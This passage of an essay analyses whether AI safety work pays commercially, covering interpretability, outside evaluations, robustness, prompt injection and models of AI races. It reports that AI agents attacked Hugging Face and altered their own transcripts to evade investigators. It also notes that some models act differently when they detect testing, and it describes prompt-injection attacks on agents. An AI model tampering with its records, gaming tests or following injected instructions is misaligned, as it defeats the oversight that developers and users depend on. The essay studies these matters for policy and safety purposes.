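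The DeepMind result is a further reason to doubt the strong form of the analogy. If sparse autoencoders struggle to beat simple probes at finding harmful requests, they are probably not yet a major source of better models either. Goodfire's results are more favorable to the analogy, since a company in a race would want fewer hallucinations and cheaper training. The essay also raises the problem of additionality, since companies would probably fund much of this work anyway to improve their products. The author advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, which is a better test than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

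### Whether the paying uses reduce catastrophic risk

Monitoring, debugging and custom scientific research are the uses of interpretability now closest to earning money. The scientific research has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, although it may pay for tools that safety researchers can use. Monitoring and debugging are more relevant, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that both still need much improvement.

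Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no sign of interpretability in the investigation of that attack. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The word "interpretability" doesn't appear in METR's 91-page report, and METR's investigators couldn't run the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. A monitor that reads activations would be valuable in such a case because it doesn't depend on what the agents write.

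However, the tools may not have been ready. Henry quotes DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents that reason at length in complicated settings. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are newer and are designed for this problem.

A simpler monitor might also have been enough. OpenAI said its existing system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running at the time.

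Probes have a further weakness against the most dangerous systems. Researchers can collect thousands of harmful requests from users, but they have no confirmed examples of a very capable model secretly planning to take power. They have to train a probe on milder or artificial cases and hope it detects the real thing. A developer whose probe warns of cheating may also be tempted to train the model until the warnings stop, which could either end the cheating or teach the model to cheat in a way the probe can't detect.

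Amodei eventually hopes for something like a brain scan that could find many kinds of faults in a model, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Such a scan would bear directly on catastrophic risk, but it would be harder to sell than a tool that reduces hallucinations. If it found a hidden fault, the company that paid for it would have to delay a model customers were already willing to buy.

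## Commercial returns to evaluation and robustness

Testing a model for dangerous behavior can delay a company's sales, and outsiders may not believe a good result. Evaluation therefore earns money mainly when someone other than the developer wants the results. Robustness is easier to sell because the customer often bears the loss when an attacker tricks a model.

### Who pays for tests

Developers buy outside tests for a second opinion and for credibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes some assessors who check whether a developer ran its own tests properly and others who apply independent methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, before releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, the company estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and changed its method after outside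 reviewers suggested improvements. The changes improved the estimate but did not give OpenAI anything more to sell.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants developers to let outsiders examine training runs as well as finished models, arguing that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it. These assessments could run during training without delaying a release. But according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo doubts that developers will buy them as help with debugging. A developer's own engineers are best placed to fix the faults it already cares about, and it has the least interest in the faults it needs an outsider to investigate. If Apollo is right, the most valuable tests for preventing a catastrophe are unlikely to bring developers commercial returns.

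Businesses that use AI want to know whether a model will work in their own offices. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the company's head of AI says that many existing evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. Some of these tests grew out of efforts to advertise new models, which may explain the gaps.

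Governments want evidence that doesn't come from the company they may have to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says one benefit of outside testing is an independent check on companies' claims, but it thinks the science of testing is not yet mature enough to certify that a system is safe.

Insurers could charge AI developers less if their systems test well. Suppose an AI accident would cost $1 billion and an insurer thinks the chance of one in any year is between 0.1% and 2%. The fair annual premium is then between $1 million and $20 million. A test that placed a developer near the bottom of that range could save it millions of dollars a year. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes it hard for this market to start.

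### The testing trade in late 2026

Companies still do most testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of them. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and a small set of charities, companies and governments funds them.

More money arrived in the second half of 2026. In August METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company to try to provoke bad behavior from new models and test the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. This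 is a forecast of the firms' spending on building capacity, not the price of a contract.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and reports early talks with Hugging Face.

Apollo and METR, like Goodfire, are among the four groups that OpenAI chose in November. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and test the systems that monitor its models. Apollo's price isn't public, but at a hypothetical salary of $300,000 a year, six people would cost $600,000 for four months, very little for a company with more than $40 billion in annualized revenue.

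Secrecy adds to the cost of testing. An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's servers reveals the questions to the owner, who could then train on them. In the summer of 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a small Google model on encrypted hardware, so that Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model. MINT reports that the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense was legal agreements and checking code. Google received a confidential report and the public got no safety score, so the exercise couldn't have won Google customers.

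The law may soon create demand for independent audits. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission them and publish summaries. Until then, outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### When the developer pays its examiner

An evaluator paid by developers has a reason to please them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. OpenAI paid Haize Labs to attack its models to find weaknesses, but one of the firm's leaders told Sherwood News that someone with no conflict of interest needs to do this work.

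The Accenture deal shows how hard that is to arrange. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company says the money should come from an industry pool or the government. Neither source exists yet. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it can afford to lose Anthropic's fees. But it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a harsh report could damage a business relationship that it values apart from the fees.

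Refusing developers' money solves only part of the problem, because developers also control what evaluators may see and publish. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier companies, but it also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its June 2026 post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Readers have less reason to trust a favorable report if the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation that found that both companies sought control over what auditors published. The companies said they were protecting confidential information.

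Apollo later got better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

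The prospect of future work may affect evaluators' independence as much as current pay. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. Bak-Coleman thinks the rules can't deal with an evaluator that fears losing access to the next model if its report is harsh, and that they don't cover recent employment or pending job offers. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the members' ties to AI companies through staff and donors.

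Personal ties are common in such a small field. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, the preference training researcher, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. These ties don't show that anyone changed a result, and people who have worked at AI companies are often the ones who know how to test a model. But the ties make it harder for outsiders to trust the result, and that trust is part of what a developer pays for.

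AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free use of several companies' models. Its head, Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. The second idea removes the incentive to be lenient with a customer, because leniency would win the auditor no extra business. The Illinois law has developers commission their own audits, which by itself doesn't stop them from looking for a lenient auditor.

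### How a test can make safety profitable

A hypothetical example illustrates the value of a trustworthy test. Suppose half of developers sell a secure AI agent and half sell an insecure one. Customers would pay $50 a month more for a secure agent, and security costs the developer $20 a month per customer. If customers can't tell the agents apart, both kinds sell for the same price, and the developer of a secure agent earns $20 less per customer each month.

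Now suppose there is a test that secure agents pass 90% of the time and insecure ones 30%. Three-quarters of the agents that pass are secure, compared with one-eighth of those that fail. Customers will therefore pay

(0.75 − 0.125) × $50 = $31.25

more for an agent that has passed. Making an agent secure raises its chance of passing by 60 percentage points, so it brings in an extra 0.6 × $31.25, or $18.75. That is still less than the $20 it costs. With a better test, which secure agents pass 95% of the time and insecure ones 10%, the same calculation gives about $36, and security becomes profitable. So even an honest and fairly informative test may not be accurate enough to change what developers do.

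Cheating weakens the signal further. If a careless developer can spend $5 a month training its agent to pass without making it secure, nearly every agent passes and customers stop paying extra for one that does. A model may also pass without being secure even if nobody intended it. Evaluators told Axios that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good score may not predict how a model will behave in actual use.

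A test can also reward the wrong thing, as when carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that crash testers hit. In AI, the risk is that a safety test mostly measures a model's general capability, which developers would compete to improve anyway.

### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often ordinary improvements in capability are presented as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

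They first gave each model a single capability score. They ran 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the results on a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average along which the models differ most. If z₁, z₂ and so on are a model's scaled results and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, its capability score is

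w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

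| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answering questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
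| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite known tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. In those cases, commercial work mostly improves safety scores, rather than safety work producing the commercial benefits people hope for. A company makes its model more capable because customers will pay for it, and the "safety" score rises as a side effect. The higher score can help with marketing, but it gives the company no reason to do safety work that it would otherwise have skipped.

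The Brier score, another common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. The Brier score is more closely correlated because it adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

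The negative correlations compare different companies' models, so they don't show that making one model more capable makes it easier to trick. With only 26 models, a correlation of −31% could also be due to chance, but the results for biology and sycophancy are too strong for that. More capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since a useless test would also have one.

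The models in the study are now old, but later work has found more problems with safety scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same ability generally ranked models in a similar order, while tests of the same kind of safety often did not. The researchers don't conclude that the safety tests are bad, because a quality like "harmlessness" may have many separate parts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks for agents, which is too weak to infer that they measure one underlying quality. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks disappeared when the researchers included more models.

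These results suggest that nobody can yet give AI models a safety grade comparable to the star ratings car buyers use. A developer with dozens of safety tests to choose from can usually find one on which its model comes first, so customers who know this will pay little extra for a model because of that ranking.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

For years researchers thought that a model resistant to hostile inputs had to perform worse on ordinary ones. The belief came from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered pictures as well as normal ones. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT used it to train a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The model correctly classified 46% of pictures altered by a strong attack and about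 87% of normal pictures, compared with about 95% of normal pictures for an ordinary model.

Some of the same researchers later explained why such a loss could be unavoidable. They imagined a task with one reliable clue, which is right 95% of the time and which an attacker can't change, and many faint clues that an attacker can reverse. The faint clues taken together are almost always right, so an ordinary model relies on them. They proved that if a model is wrong on a share d of normal inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

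(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × d = 19d.

A model with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Improving on that requires training the model not to use the faint clues, which raises its error rate on ordinary inputs closer to 5%.

*Safetywashing* reports that among 63 image models trained to resist attacks, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less resistant to deliberate alterations (a correlation of −41.8%). But accuracy on unaltered photographs that happen to confuse models was almost perfectly correlated with ordinary accuracy (97.9%). Competition therefore improves robustness to naturally confusing photographs by itself, but not robustness to deliberate alterations.

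The proof applies to an invented task, and the loss in accuracy has turned out to be smaller on real pictures. By 2024, after training on far more data, much of it artificial, the best robust models for CIFAR-10 reached about 94% accuracy on normal pictures, but only 74% on pictures altered by an attack. The loss in accuracy on normal pictures had nearly disappeared, though achieving this took more computing power.

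Language model developers can also leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier, a second system that checks the model's inputs and outputs. This need not make the model worse at mathematics or translation, but it requires extra computing and causes false refusals, in which the classifier blocks a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) measured false refusals across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying qualities explained 77% of the differences between models. One was strictness. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. But another group of tests for harmful behavior didn't show this trade-off, so a developer can avoid some harms without annoying customers with more false refusals.

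Better engineering has made the filters that block jailbreaks much cheaper to run. In an automated test that Anthropic reported in early 2025, its classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer customers' requests would pay another $237 million.

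A year later Anthropic described a version that added about 1% to the computing cost, or $10 million for the same company, and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It uses a simple probe on the model's activations to screen every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The cheap probes that did well in DeepMind's interpretability research have thus also reduced the cost of robustness. This lowers the alignment tax considerably, though the filter is still a net expense unless customers value it.

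### Prompt injection as a selling point

Customers value protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. An assistant that follows these instructions might send a company's files to a stranger. The victim is usually the paying customer, so a developer that fails to prevent the attack can lose sales. By contrast, a customer who asks a model for help with a crime would prefer weaker safeguards.

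Anthropic advertised this kind of resistance when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It published results for its own model and its competitors' models on a test by Gray Swan, a security firm. The models are now out of date, but the figures show what the selling point means in practice.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
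| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Each figure is the chance that at least one attack succeeded, so lower is better. Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead, which could reasonably have led a business to choose it over similar agents. But an attacker who made a hundred attempts still succeeded at least once 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that figure would be about 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). It is lower probably because the model resisted some attacks consistently while remaining weak against others.

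Figures like these can help a company win customers from its rivals, but they are a weaker guide to how safe those customers will be. An agent that reads thousands of emails gives attackers many chances, and real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it. In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Prompt injection could therefore be a lasting source of competition, since each company will have to keep improving to stay ahead. This competition could also draw engineers away from dangers that customers don't ask about.

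### Security firms and cyber-defense

Some people have made a lot of money from robustness research. Yaron Singer studied how to fool machine learning systems as a professor at Harvard, then co-founded Robust Intelligence, which sold software for testing and protecting AI models. Cisco agreed to buy it in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for more than $600 million, according to press reports. The same year, F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, and Check Point bought Lakera, which specialized in detecting prompt injection.

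These sales are good evidence that knowing how to attack and defend models has commercial value. The buyers were established security companies that wanted to add AI protection to their existing products, and the money went to founders and investors, not to the developers whose race worries safety researchers. Protective software may still help those developers indirectly, because a business with good protection can safely use a less robust model. That makes the model easier to sell, but gives its developer less reason to make it more robust.

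*10 AI Startups Catching The Channel's Eye* (Millward, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects businesses to spend $86 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2027, about 40% more than in 2026. That would be about 2.4% of all AI spending. The total is so broad that it is weak evidence of what anyone will pay for robustness research.

AI developers want a share of this money too. Their models are good at finding weaknesses in software, which companies can then fix and criminals can exploit. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that cyber-defense will become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI held a separate session on its Astra model's cybersecurity abilities the day the model launched, and Sam Altman has been promoting the company's tools to electricity companies. The infrastructure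 company Modal already uses such models in place of some of its expensive outside consultants.

Dotan and colleagues found it unclear how much revenue this would bring. Some of the demand may be temporary, because many of the weaknesses are in old software and need fixing only once. But budgets seem to be moving from older security products to AI tools.

Cyber-defense is an unusual commercial return to safety work. Companies are selling an ability that comes from making models more capable, and safety evaluators test for that ability because it is dangerous. Customers need the defense partly because the same companies and their competitors have made attacks easier. Dotan and colleagues observe that the safety-conscious and the financially ambitious people inside these companies can agree on cybersecurity. That may help defenders, but it gives the companies a commercial reason to improve the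 skill that worries their evaluators.

### Two government programs

In 2019 DARPA began a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. The program aimed to develop a theory of why models can be deceived, defenses that would work against many kinds of attack, and a reliable way to test those defenses. DARPA focused mainly on military systems and promised no particular commercial return.

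The DARPA program delivered the testing tools, but no general defense emerged. In 2021 its researchers released a free testbed called Armory and test datasets, and the program also supported a free collection of attack and defense software that IBM had started. By 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's AI office. Because the tools are free, their commercial benefit is as hard to trace as that of DARPA's work on explainable AI.

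Britain's Safeguarded AI program was more openly commercial. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research for the British government, set aside £59 million for it. The goal is a "gatekeeper", a system that checks another AI's plans against a mathematical model of the world and approves only those it can prove are safe enough. A power grid operator, for example, might let an AI balance supply and demand if the gatekeeper could prove that the chance of a blackout would stay below an agreed limit. The agency hoped such guarantees would bring the economic benefits of powerful AI to industries where a mistake would be too damaging.

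By the end of 2025, the program had funded mathematical research, software and early studies of possible uses. No major industry was relying on a gatekeeper yet, though that is a short time for research this ambitious. The approach is hard to commercialize because a proof is only as good as the model of the world behind it, and somebody has to build and check a new model for each industry. A grid operator might pay for that because engineers already understand grids well. But most customers want general-purpose assistants, and nobody has a comparable model of everything such an assistant might do on the internet.

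## Who captures the returns and what that does to a race

Preference training, model monitoring and defenses against prompt injection have all brought in money, but income from safety work doesn't necessarily let a company slow down. Rivals may copy the work, and a rival that loses customers to the company has more reason to hurry.

### Knowledge shared and customers taken

A company's research can help its rivals by giving them something to learn from, but it can also hurt them by taking their customers. The two effects usually occur together, so a rival's profits reflect only the net result. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects using data on US firms.

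Their method works because firms with similar technology don't always sell to the same customers. They measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they held, and in the market by comparing the industries they sold in. A firm is probably learning from its neighbors in technology if their research raises its value, and probably losing business to its neighbors in the market if their research lowers it. To avoid mistaking a general boom for a spillover, they used changes in tax breaks for research. They found that the gains from learning were larger than the losses of business, and that the social return on research was at least twice the private return.

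Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap. Their calculation also shows where the private return comes from:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) ≈ 14%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) ≈ 58%

The 2.345 is a typical firm's output divided by its accumulated research. The 0.015 is what the research adds to the firm's own output, the 0.043 is the output it takes from rivals, and the 0.231 is what other firms gain from the knowledge. Business taken from rivals accounts for about 10 of the 14 percentage points of private return. The social return excludes it because rivals lose what the firm gains.

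That split is rough. Lucking and colleagues treated all firms as alike and assumed that half of the value rivals lose comes from lost output and half from lower prices. The 2013 study put the private return at about 21%, mainly because it found a larger effect of research on the firm's own output.

This complicates the inequality sB + eH > C. The captured return, sB, gives a company a reason to do safety work, but any part of it that comes from winning a rival's customers puts more pressure on that rival. Lucking and colleagues also found that from 1995 onward, firms tended to do more research when their competitors did, and that this tendency grew stronger. The leading AI companies use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers, so both effects are probably strong among them. An average across American industry can't show which is stronger among them.

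### How leakage changes the amount of research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how much research two competitors will do when some of it leaks. Each firm first chooses how much research to do to cut its production costs, then how much to produce. A share β of the benefit of each firm's research reaches the other firm free. If the firms decide separately, each does this much research:

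x = (a − A)(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy the product, and A is the cost of making one unit before any research. The price falls by b for each extra unit sold, and γ determines how quickly research becomes expensive. As β rises, x always falls, because each firm's research spending does more to lower its competitor's costs.

The firms could instead choose their research together and still compete for customers. The table uses invented numbers (a − A = $70 and bγ = 2) and measures research by how much it lowers the firm's own unit cost.

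| Share that leaks | Own research, deciding separately | Total cost cut per firm | Own research, deciding together | Total cost cut per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $20.00 | $8.75 | $8.75 |
| Half | $15.56 | $23.33 | $15.56 | $23.33 |
| All | $10.00 | $20.00 | $28.00 | $56.00 |

When the two firms decide separately how much research to do and half of each firm's research leaks to the other, each does less research but ends up with lower costs than if nothing had leaked, because it also benefits from the other's work. Publishing research can therefore reduce spending on research and still leave everyone with more of the results.

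Firms that decide on research together do more of it than firms that decide separately only if more than half of it leaks to competitors. A competitor's research hurts a firm by lowering the competitor's costs and helps it through whatever leaks, and the two effects cancel out when β, the share that leaks, is one half. Joint decisions lead to less research below that point, because each firm stops trying to take the other's customers, and more above it, because each counts the benefit to the other.

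This model has no catastrophe in it and no prize for finishing first, so it can't say what leakage does to an AI race.

### A worked example of a race

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two firms are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each has one unit of effort and puts s of it into safety and 1 − s into speed. If a firm wins, s is also the chance that its system avoids disaster. This last assumption comes from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes.

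Suppose safety work also has a commercial spillover that speeds up development. Each unit of it adds θ to the firm's own speed and λ to its rival's. If the rival puts t into safety, the two speeds are

own speed = 1 − s + θs + λt

rival's speed = 1 − t + θt + λs.

A firm's chance of winning is one half plus its own speed minus its rival's, which simplifies to

1/2 − (1 − θ + λ)(s − t).

The firm gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is therefore

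s × [1/2 − (1 − θ + λ)(s − t)].

More safety makes a win more likely to end well but makes winning less likely. The payoff is highest where a small change in s makes no difference to it, so its derivative with respect to s is zero:

1/2 − (1 − θ + λ)(2s − t) = 0.

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium t = s, and

s = 1 ÷ [2(1 − θ + λ)].

With no spillover, each firm puts half of its effort into safety and has a speed of 1/2. If θ is 1/4 and each firm keeps its spillover private (λ = 0), the share of effort going to safety rises to 2/3 and speed stays at 1/2. Each unit of safety work now reduces a firm's lead by less, so the firm does more of it, enough to offset the entire gain in speed.

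If the spillover leaks completely, so that θ and λ are both 1/4, safety returns to 1/2, its level without any spillover, while speed rises to 3/4. Safety work now speeds up the rival as much as the firm itself, so it reduces the firm's lead by as much as it would with no spillover. The payoff doesn't depend on the race's speed, but if a faster race is itself more dangerous, as Nielsen fears, the firms would have been better off if safety work had never had a commercial use. Preference training, which rivals soon copied, looks more like this case than the private one.

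Leakage can also make firms less safe than they would be with no spillover. If safety work helps only the rival (θ = 0 and λ = 1/4), each firm cuts its safety effort to 2/5.

These results depend on how firms win. Suppose instead that the ratio of speeds decides the race, so that a firm's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of the two speeds. The firm still chooses s to maximize its chance of winning multiplied by s. When both firms have the same speed v, the best choice satisfies

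1/s = (1 − θ + λ) ÷ 2v.

Each firm's speed is v = 1 − (1 − θ − λ)s, and substituting this gives

s = 2 ÷ [3(1 − θ) − λ].

| Spillover | Safety if the difference in speed decides | Speed | Safety if the ratio of speeds decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Private (θ = 1/4, λ = 0) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 1/3 |
| Fully leaked (θ = λ = 1/4) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

A private return makes both kinds of race safer. Complete leakage undoes that improvement in one kind, but removes the risk of disaster in the other, where the ratio of the firms' speeds determines their chances of winning. Speeding up both firms in that race makes a given lead matter less, so a firm gains less by cutting safety. An extra 0.01 of speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points if both firms have a speed of 1/3, but by only 0.5 points if both have a speed of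 1/2.

It isn't clear which kind of race AI companies are in. The difference version fits a market where most customers sign up with whoever releases a month earlier, however fast everyone is moving. The ratio version fits a market where customers compare products and a small lead matters less as all the products improve. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide the winner.

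### When a shared breakthrough doesn't make anyone safer

Safety can also fail to improve when research makes it cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and tell every company. A company could use the discovery to build the same system more safely, or to build a more powerful and riskier one to beat its rivals, much as some drivers with air bags may have driven faster. In some versions of the model, the added risk cancels the whole safety benefit.

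The exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it can, because it can't easily convert extra safety into extra power. So a small breakthrough may help most when companies care little about safety. If they are moderately careful, only a large breakthrough is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to raise the total risk, since that requires quite restrictive assumptions.

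### More firms, less safety

Commercial returns might also attract more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

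Once the number of competing firms passes a threshold, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Profits from safety research would presumably act like extra resources. If so, they could reduce the risk when there are few competitors and increase it when there are many.

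Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can benefit from a credible promise to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. Gan (2026) is less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs competing while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three.

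In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. Each lab goes too fast partly because it bears only some of the harm it might cause and partly because it wants to win. Removing only the competition to win closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But this share depends on which cause one removes first, and the average over both orders is 65%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose that pace, so we can't use the model to judge how strongly real companies are racing.

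A firm that captures a return and pulls ahead may also make its rivals less careful. The worked example doesn't show this effect. If only one firm had the private spillover, it would raise its safety effort to 2/3 and its rival would stay at 1/2. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Pairs of people played a simple AI race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. This evidence is only suggestive, because players in a short game have no customers, shareholders or regulator.

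### Weak rules that backfire

The company that trains a general-purpose model also shares the returns with businesses that adapt it for use in, say, a hospital or a law firm. If the company makes the model safer, those businesses have less safety work to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed that this arrangement can cause a safety rule to reduce safety.

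Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer brings its model to a safety level of 6, and a hospital supplier adapts it and raises the level to 8. If the developer stopped at 4, the supplier would make up only part of the difference, and both would earn less from the less safe product. A regulator then requires the supplier to reach at least 7. Now, if the developer stops at 4, the supplier has to raise the level to 7. The developer therefore stops at 4 to save money, and the finished product is less safe than before, at 7 instead of 8.

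In their model, rules backfire only if they require no more safety than the market already provides. Rules that bind only the developer don't backfire. Well-chosen minimum standards for both companies can raise safety and make both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will do less in response.

The backfiring effect doesn't appear in every model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one developer selling to several competing businesses and found that minimum standards never reduced safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost assumptions and partly to their not modeling competition and bargaining between the companies directly. Both models are too stylized to predict what a particular law would do, but because their results differ, it is worth checking who would bear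 the cost of a mild rule before assuming it is harmless.

Tsoy also shows how a developer's share of the returns affects its decisions. If customers pay by subscription, the developer's share of their savings from a safer model depends on its bargaining power. If that share is half, a safety improvement that costs $10 million and saves customers $15 million brings the developer only $7.5 million, so the developer doesn't make it. The customers would together pay more, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has decided. The customers, by contrast, spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit, because each is partly trying to take business from the others. Tsoy's model covers errors such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophic risk.

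### The publication dilemma

A company with a profitable safety method faces the conflict that Arrow saw in all research. Publishing the method can make its rivals safer, but takes away the advantage that paid for the work. This is one possible reason for a company not to publish safety research.

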